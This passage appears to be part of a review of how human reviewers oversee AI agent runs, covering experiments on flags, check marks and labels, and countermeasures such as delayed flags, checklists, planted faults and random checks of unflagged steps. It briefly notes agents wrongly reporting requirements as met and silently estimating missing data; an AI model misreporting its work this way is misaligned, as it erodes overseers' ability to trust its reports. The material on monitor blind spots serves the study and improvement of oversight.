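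In a much larger experiment, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*) tested a less conspicuous label. They had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four code changes, and a line in each change's description said whether the author had used AI. The line made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. But they rated the same code as better when it supposedly came from a principal engineer than when it came from someone at the lowest level.

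The two results are compatible. Khojah and colleagues highlighted a label on particular lines, where it could draw attention, while Butler and colleagues put an ordinary sentence above the whole change, which gave engineers no reason to focus on one line over another. Some engineers may also have missed the sentence, since the researchers didn't check whether each engineer noticed it. Almost all the engineers also used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research at a Chinese company in which reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI-assisted authors as less competent, while those who had adopted it did not.

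People are also poor judges of which marks affect them. Butler and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study of code review in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% said they had. Asking reviewers whether a badge influenced them is therefore unlikely to show whether it did.

### When the checks pass

A passed check works like an "all clear" signal, and an agent's run may contain dozens of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when the signal is wrong. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a visible check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that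 the checks covered only basic functionality.

Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, people resolved 28. For 34 of the 43 they didn't resolve, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had resolved the defect, so their confidence barely indicated whether the code was right.

Few people relied on the passed check alone. The table shows how far they got.

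| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Resolved it | 28 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the example would not. In most failures, people did extra checks but not the one that would have exposed the defect. A reviewer of an agent's run could likewise open many unflagged steps and still not ask the right question about any of them.

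People spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. The longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference may come partly from that extra work and not only from people giving up early on the defects they missed.

The experiment had no group that worked without checks, so it can't show how many defects people missed because the checks passed. Some defects were hard to find, and the share of defects that people resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Passing the checks was also an unusually unreliable sign that a solution was sound. Half of the agent's solutions that passed at first were defective, whereas in the 200-step run an unflagged step has a 99.5% chance of being sound. People who had learned to trust more reliable tests would have trusted these checks far too much.

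Participants adapted to some extent after the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Participants were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice may account for part of the gain. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", which a reviewer at work would have less reason to suspect.

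Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They propose that a failure briefly restores scrutiny and that one success is enough to end it, but they call the evidence suggestive.

The evidence is very thin. The 11 cases come from six people, and even if each case were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 29% to 71% for the first group and less than 1% to 41% for the second. The pattern also doesn't quite fit the explanation. People resolved about 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure in that round, so if the extra care simply wore off, detection should return to about that rate, not fall to 9%. Perhaps a success after a failure is especially reassuring,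 or perhaps these six people were less thorough or less skilled. If the effect is real, a correct flag might make a reviewer more careful with the next step but not with one much later in the run.

Experienced developers also rely heavily on tests in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, most of them at one large company. Some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct, partly because they found agent-written code hard to review. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when a patch was labeled machine-generated, so such labels may encourage reliance on tests.

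A mark can also fail because people don't notice it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied attacks that deceive people through their AI agents. About 76% of users said they checked the agent's work, but only 24% noticed the security disclaimer shown at the start. One user explained that they had been focused on solving problems. In the same way, people could easily overlook a permanent notice that "some steps were not checked".

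### Green check marks on an agent's answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the view of a web-browsing agent's run and tested whether people found more errors with it. Their three studies had 12 participants each. In the first, people used the existing interface, which has no marks for possible errors. One task asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it usually estimated one. It did this for six people, and only three of them noticed.

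The second study tested three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Going by their explanations, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which may also explain why the flowchart did badly.

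The final design therefore built on the list. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that the result was unknown, and a red X that something contradicted it. Clicking an item led to highlighted passages and screenshots from the run. The researchers made these marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met it.

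Each participant judged four answers with this design and four with the existing one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the existing one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages reported for each type of response imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more right answers.

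People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one. When they missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. Neither result is secure with 12 participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the web to redo the agent's task, which people who check an agent's work every day would seldom do. This may have hidden differences between the designs.

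Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that check marks on requirements that weren't met contributed to the false confidence. One participant said of the check mark, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". Researchers could test this by showing people the same wrong answer, with a check mark on the failed requirement for some and no mark for others.

Some indirect evidence supports their suspicion. People using HANSEL, which highlights the pages an agent relied on, also became much more confident but corrected hardly any more wrong answers. In the code review experiment, the automated comments pointed mostly to problems, and confidence barely changed. Marks that show evidence or success may therefore reassure people more than marks that show problems, but the three studies differ in many other ways.

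Labels can also lead people to review less when accepting them takes a single click. In Adeniji and colleagues' review of automatic labels, the reviewer confirmed all of a run's labels at once in 67 of 90 runs instead of answering each question separately. The review's only evidence that the "correct answer" label was accurate comes from those 67 confirmations. The reviewer may well have read each run carefully first, but the confirmations can't show whether they did.

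### Following the agent's own path

People's attention can narrow even when a display has no flags. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each website contained one manipulative design, such as a preselected checkbox for consent to data sharing. People could pause the recording or stop the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

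The paper reports "attentional tunneling" toward the agent's chosen path. Several participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Participants said they hadn't noticed a manipulative design after 66% of the tasks they watched an agent do, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. The difference is about 12 tasks out of 176, and the study didn't track eye movements, so the evidence for tunneling comes mostly from the interviews.

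Still, people who watched the agent avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. This was partly due to Operator, which had avoided many of these designs by itself in earlier tests. People also tended to stop the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't recognized the manipulation.

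That strategy works for faults that show up in the agent's behaviour, but it is less useful when the agent missed something, such as a cheaper product on another page.

### Reviews that take minutes and reviews that take hours

Most of these experiments used tasks that people could finish in minutes, and even the code reviews took less than an hour on average. Reading a long run carefully takes much longer. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators examined 20 research agent runs, which averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims each. One pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, or about one to two and a half hours per run. The annotators agreed closely on individual judgments (a kappa of 0.83), so people can review long runs consistently if they have enough time and check every item.

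In a faster audit, reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial agent system and compared their findings with an AI model's verdict only at the end. They had particular trouble with runs in which the agent used the wrong tool partway through but happened to reach the right result. Neither audit tested how seeing flags first affects reviewers, and it is unclear whether flags matter more or less in the second hour of a review than in the first ten minutes.

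At the largest AI companies, people never open most runs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of the flagged ones. OpenAI's own reporting implies that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding runs go on to further review. If people read only flagged transcripts, they catch none of the faults in the others, so d0 is zero. However carefully they read, the share of faults they find then can't exceed the monitors' hit rate.

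## Countermeasures and how well they work

A good countermeasure raises d0, the share of unflagged faults that reviewers find, without greatly lowering d1, the share of flagged faults they find. The gain also has to be worth the extra time. Psychologists have tested several candidates, mostly on students who searched medical images or arrays of letters, but none of these experiments used agent runs.

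### Looking without the flags first

If flags steer the search or cut it short, the viewer could hide them until the reviewer has looked around. The 2022 experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this idea. In each condition, students with brief training judged 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a red box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box. Another 225 boxes appeared on images without a cancer, so 20% of all boxes were on a cancer, close to the 23% precision of the flagger in the 200-step run.

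In the first experiment, students either saw the boxes immediately or could ask for them after giving an answer. When they had to ask, they did so on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when the image contained a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers this way, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but they also raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). A "show flags" button would probably have a similar effect, because many reviewers wouldn't press it.

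In the second experiment, the boxes always appeared after students gave their first answer, which they could then change. Students missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. When the box was correct, delaying it increased the share of missed cancers from 6% to 11%, perhaps because students stuck to their first answer. When a cancer had no box, the timing made no reliable difference.

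Delay therefore lowers detection by about 5 percentage points for correctly marked cancers and raises it for the rest. The averages imply a gain for the rest of about 15 points if the overall figures weight the three kinds of image equally, and about 28 if they weight every cancer equally. On those estimates, delay lowers overall detection once the marks catch more than 74% to 85% of cancers. The 75% hit rate of the flagger in the 200-step run is near the lower end of that range. But people may search less carefully when better marks are visible from the start, as they did with the better cues in the experiment with circled letters, and delay would then help more.

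The improvement is harder to interpret because students answered only "present" or "absent". A student who believed a misplaced box on an image with cancer was marked correct without having seen the cancer. Second looks lasted half a second on average, so students hardly searched again. However, misplaced boxes on healthy images caused about as many false alarms whether or not they were delayed, so delay did not obviously make students more willing to believe a box. Some students probably did find the cancer on the first look. Finding the actual fault matters in agent runs, because a reviewer who rejects a faulty run over a false flag will then repair the wrong step.

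Moher and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that wrong marks do the most harm when they are visible from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read a mammogram unaided before they turn on the marks. However, one eye-tracking study found that people covered less of the image on this first pass when they knew marks would follow, as if they were relying on the marks to catch what they missed. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists read unaided, then revised their answers with AI. Accuracy improved, but all four worked in that order, so the study can't show whether the order helped.

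Reading all 200 steps of a run without flags would take more than three hours at a minute per step, and would remove the main reason for having flags. A faster approach is to spend the first twenty minutes on the steps where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those that set the sample size or the scoring rule. The reviewer would write down any problems before turning on the flags. Nobody seems to have tested this on agent runs, but one reason to try it is that developers who started from ChatGPT's code review did no better than unaided ones.

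### Warning people that the marks can be wrong

A warning is easy to add. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested mild and strong warnings in three experiments with 40 people each. The mild warning said that the software's marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. People who read it did no better than people who had read that the marks were very helpful.

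The group given the strong warning read that the marks were often incorrect, followed by the instruction "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that the marks were accurate and should be used. When half of the images contained a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box and raised fewer false alarms, without missing more of the correctly marked cancers. When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

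These results are less encouraging for agent runs than they look. Faulty steps are rare, so the second result is probably the better guide. In both cases, the warning failed to reliably help people find cancers that had no box, which are the closest match to a fault in an unflagged part of a run. In the experiment with frequent cancers, the warned group averaged 1.6 seconds per image against 1.7 for the comparison group, so there is no sign that it searched for longer. The comparison group was also told to use the marks, so some of the difference may come from people in that group trusting the marks more than they otherwise would have.

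A strong warning is also awkward to put in a product, because telling reviewers to ignore the flags leaves little reason to show them. Even when people read this instruction, the boxes still affected their answers.

Telling reviewers how the flagger works may be more useful than telling them it can fail, because it tells them where to look. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people performed substantially better with an automated aid when the instructions explained simple features of its algorithm. For an agent run, the instructions could say, "This flagger looks for failed commands and does not check sampling decisions."

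Inexperienced reviewers may need such help most. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included normal scans that the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings, and the result concerns false marks, not missing ones. Taib and colleagues found that experience did not protect breast-screening readers from missing unmarked cancers.

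### Marking everything that could be a target

Another approach is to mark every possible target, which shows people where to look without favouring any place. Two papers titled *Errors in visual search* tested this with people looking for a T among Ls on a noisy background. Some letters were so faint that people could overlook them.

In the earlier *Errors in visual search* (2024), 20 people saw each display twice, and on some of the repeats a yellow square surrounded every letter. The squares reduced misses but slowed people down. When a display had no T, people were 0.6 seconds faster on the second viewing without squares, but 0.5 seconds slower with them. The squares mostly prevented errors that a person would otherwise have made on both viewings, which suggests that they revealed letters people consistently overlooked.

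Two other measures tested in the same paper, a yellow dot that jumped to a random place every half second and a large square that spiralled outward from the centre, encouraged people to look around without showing them where the letters were. Neither reduced misses. A reminder such as "don't forget to check the other steps" gives a reviewer no more information than the dot did, so it may not work any better.

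The 2025 *Errors in visual search* tracked people's eyes during the same task. Again the squares helped only with the faintest targets. With the squares, people's gaze landed nearer to letters they would otherwise have skipped, and most of the faint targets they still missed were ones they had looked at without recognizing. People were not measurably slower in the experiment where half of the displays had squares, but they took longer to find the easier targets in the one where only a quarter did. The slowdown may therefore shrink as people get used to the squares.

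In an agent run, the counterparts of the faint letters are choices buried inside steps, such as a threshold in a configuration file, a filter that drops incomplete records or a default the agent never changed. The equivalent measure would highlight every such choice without marking any as suspicious. Putting a badge on all 200 steps of a run would not have the same effect, because the list already shows every step. *HANSEL* comes closer by highlighting the information an answer relied on, although its highlights raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

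The review time depends on how many choices a run contains. If there are 40 and each takes two minutes to judge, the reviewer needs 80 minutes, compared with 26 for the 13 flags. A model would also have to find the choices, and it would miss some. Even a complete set of highlights would help only with faults that reviewers would otherwise not look at. The squares didn't make people much better at recognizing a T once they were looking at it, and a bad scoring rule is harder to recognize than a T.

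A checklist goes further by making people answer for each kind of target. In an experiment described in the 2024 paper, people searched for several targets at once, some specific, like a particular hammer, and some broad, like any animal. They often missed the broad ones. Of the remedies tried, only a full checklist helped. It required people to state whether each target was there, which made the search much slower. A reviewer could likewise be required to answer "Did the agent change the sample size? Did it drop any data?" before approving a run. This seems to suit agent runs better than coloured squares do, because the questions specify what to judge as well as where to look.

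### Flags with more than one level

A graded flag shows how likely it is to be right. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested such flags on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students decided which of 100 containers to repair while also doing an arithmetic task. The control system raised 68 alerts, and 43% of them were correct. One group saw every alert in red, while the other groups saw the same number of alerts divided into two or three colours. The students knew how often each colour was right, but they couldn't inspect the containers themselves.

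| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were correct | 43% | 88%, 29% | 88%, 50%, 18% |
| Alerts that students acted on | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 |
| Bad containers repaired (estimate) | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Good containers repaired (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |

The estimates assume that students couldn't tell correct alerts from false ones of the same colour, which is reasonable because they had only the colour to judge by. Grading roughly halved the unnecessary repairs but did not reliably reduce the number of bad containers that students left unrepaired.

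Students who had three colours ignored almost every yellow alert, although about six of the 34 were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated yellow like green, reducing the four possible signals to two. If so, one colour with a stricter cutoff might have worked just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested that alternative in *Do We Really Need More Stages?* People using the strict single-level alarm missed fewer problems than those using any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more. They probably did better because they acted on its alerts more consistently.

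If the viewer colours flags red and amber as before, the 200-step run has about four red flags, half of them correct, and nine amber ones, of which 11% are correct. Students ignored nearly all the yellow alerts when a higher share, 18%, were correct. If reviewers did the same with amber flags, they would miss one of the three faults that the flagger catches. Reviewers may behave differently because, unlike the students, they can open a flagged step and check it. But a team that adds an amber level should check whether reviewers open the amber steps.

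Giving each flag its own confidence score has done no better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports its main result in its title, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found that case-by-case confidence didn't help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed AI advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

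A flagger could instead show its two best candidates for a faulty step. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined how people used an AI's top two answers. With long texts, the suggestions helped by pointing people to a passage they had missed, which they could then check. When people failed to adopt the correct answer on some hard questions, it was often the second suggestion, so they may have fixated on the first. A viewer that shows two candidate steps could vary which one comes first to reduce this effect.

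### Separating "not checked" from "nothing found"

If the flagger skips 50 of the 200 steps, a reviewer with time to read 20 extra steps would find 0.4 faults on average by reading skipped steps, and 0.1 by reading steps the flagger checked and left unmarked. The viewer only has to show which steps were skipped, which the flagger already records. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each automatic label with whether the detector's question applied and whether the run was cut off.

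It is less obvious how the viewer should word this. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes on mammograms with a written message beside the image. Four groups of 36 to 39 people each judged 300 images, 10% of which contained a cancer. Two groups saw a message only when the system detected a possible cancer. The other two saw a message with every image, which also told them when the system detected no cancer. Within each pair, one group saw definite wording ("Cancer Present") and the other hedged wording ("Cancer Likely").

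People missed the fewest cancers when the messages were worded definitely and appeared only as alerts. Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit "absent" message to discourage searching more than no message would. If that is right, a green "checked, nothing found" label on 137 steps could do more harm than leaving them blank. It would be safer to label only the unchecked steps and explain once what a blank step means. The definite wording may have helped mainly by making people more willing to report a cancer, so its benefit isn't a reason to make flags sound more certain than they are. People also relied too much on the messages even though nothing on the image drew their eyes, so making badges less conspicuous is unlikely to prevent overreliance by itself.

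No experiment seems to have compared labeling steps "not checked" with leaving them blank in agent runs. Reviewers may stop noticing the labels, just as users in *Are You Sure?* overlooked a security disclaimer. A short list of unchecked steps that the reviewer can open may work better than 50 grey badges.

### Planting known faults

A team usually can't tell how many faults its reviewers miss, because missed faults go unrecorded. If the team plants known faults, it can count how many of those the reviewers miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a study that slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into routine clinical reading. Trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

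For agent runs, the team should plant faults in both unflagged and flagged steps, and count the two kinds separately to estimate d0 and d1. The team can also use the viewer's log to check whether a reviewer who missed a fault had opened the step containing it, because failing to open a step and failing to recognize the fault in it call for different remedies.

Precise estimates require many planted faults. If reviewers find 8 of 20 faults planted in unflagged steps, the 95% confidence interval for d0, the detection rate in those steps, runs from about 22% to 61%. If they find 40 of 100, it runs from 31% to 50%. A team that plants one fault in every tenth run would need 1,000 runs to plant 100 faults.

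Convincing faults are also hard to make. If the team changes a sample limit at step 40 but not the later results, a careful reviewer could spot the contradiction, so the team would have to rerun the agent from that step. The automatic flaggers score much better on planted errors than on natural ones, which suggests that planted faults may be easier to recognize. If so, d0 would look too high. The team also has to record every planted fault and remove it before anyone uses the run.

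Planting faults might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. In one search experiment, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. Planting makes faults more common, so reviewers might search harder, but adding one fault to every tenth run hardly changes how common they are. Researchers have also tried short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback. The 2024 *Errors in visual search* says such methods have had mixed success.

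### Random checks of unflagged steps

Teams can use planted faults to test the reviewer and random checks to test the flagger. Ordinary reviews reveal little about what a flagger misses, since people may find almost nothing that it didn't mark. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, for example, doctors using AI recorded no lesion that the AI hadn't marked with a box.

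Comparing several flaggers doesn't solve this. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 brain scans for bleeding. Two radiologists and three AI systems all called 3,517 of them negative, and only the other 385 went to further review, which confirmed 176 cases of bleeding. That count leaves out any case that all five missed. A random check of 300 of the negative scans would have helped, but even if it had found no bleeding, as many as 35 cases could have remained among the 3,517.

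That figure comes from a simple rule. If a share q of the unflagged items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no fault is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If n sampled unflagged steps contain no fault, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate among unflagged steps is about 3/n. This bound comes from setting the probability of finding no fault, (1 − q)^n, to 5% and solving for the fault rate q, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

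Random checks do little to protect a single run. In the 200-step run, a reviewer who opens 20 of the 187 unflagged steps at random has about an 11% chance (20/187) of finding the step with the one missed fault. They would have to open about 94 for an even chance. The 20 steps take 20 to 40 minutes to review, and that time would probably be better spent on unchecked steps or on steps where a mistake would do serious harm.

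Pooling the checks from many runs is more useful. If a team checks 20 unflagged steps from each of 30 runs and finds no faults among the 600, the upper bound on the fault rate is 0.5%. With 187 unflagged steps per run, that still allows almost one missed fault per run. To show that the flagger misses fewer than one fault per ten runs, the team would need to check about 5,600 steps, or 20 from each of 280 runs, without finding a fault.

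If the flagger in the example performs as assumed, 600 steps will contain about three faults. If the checkers find exactly three, the estimated fault rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.5%. If reviewers also confirm three flagged faults per run, the flagger's estimated hit rate is about 76%, with a corresponding range of 52% to 94%. Ten to twenty hours of checking would be enough to identify a flagger that misses most faults, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

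This assumes that the checker recognizes a fault when they open the step. If they recognize only half, the upper bound doubles, so 600 clean steps would be consistent with a fault rate of up to 1%, or almost two missed faults per run. An if-statement that ruins an experiment may look fine to anyone who hasn't read the design, so the checker needs more time and context for each step than an ordinary reviewer. The team can estimate what share of faults the checker recognizes by planting a few in the sample.

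The rule also assumes that the sampled steps are independent. Faults often cluster within a run, so 20 steps from each of 30 runs give the team less information than one step from each of 600 runs, although a single step from an unfamiliar run takes longer to read. The team also has to start a new count when it changes the flagger or the agent, because the old sample came from the previous setup.

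An average over all steps can hide a high fault rate in one kind of step. If only one unflagged step in 20 makes a sampling or scoring decision, a sample of 600 contains about 30 such steps, and finding no faults in those 30 leaves an upper bound of 10% on their fault rate. The team can sample more of these steps, as long as it weights the results when it estimates the overall rate.
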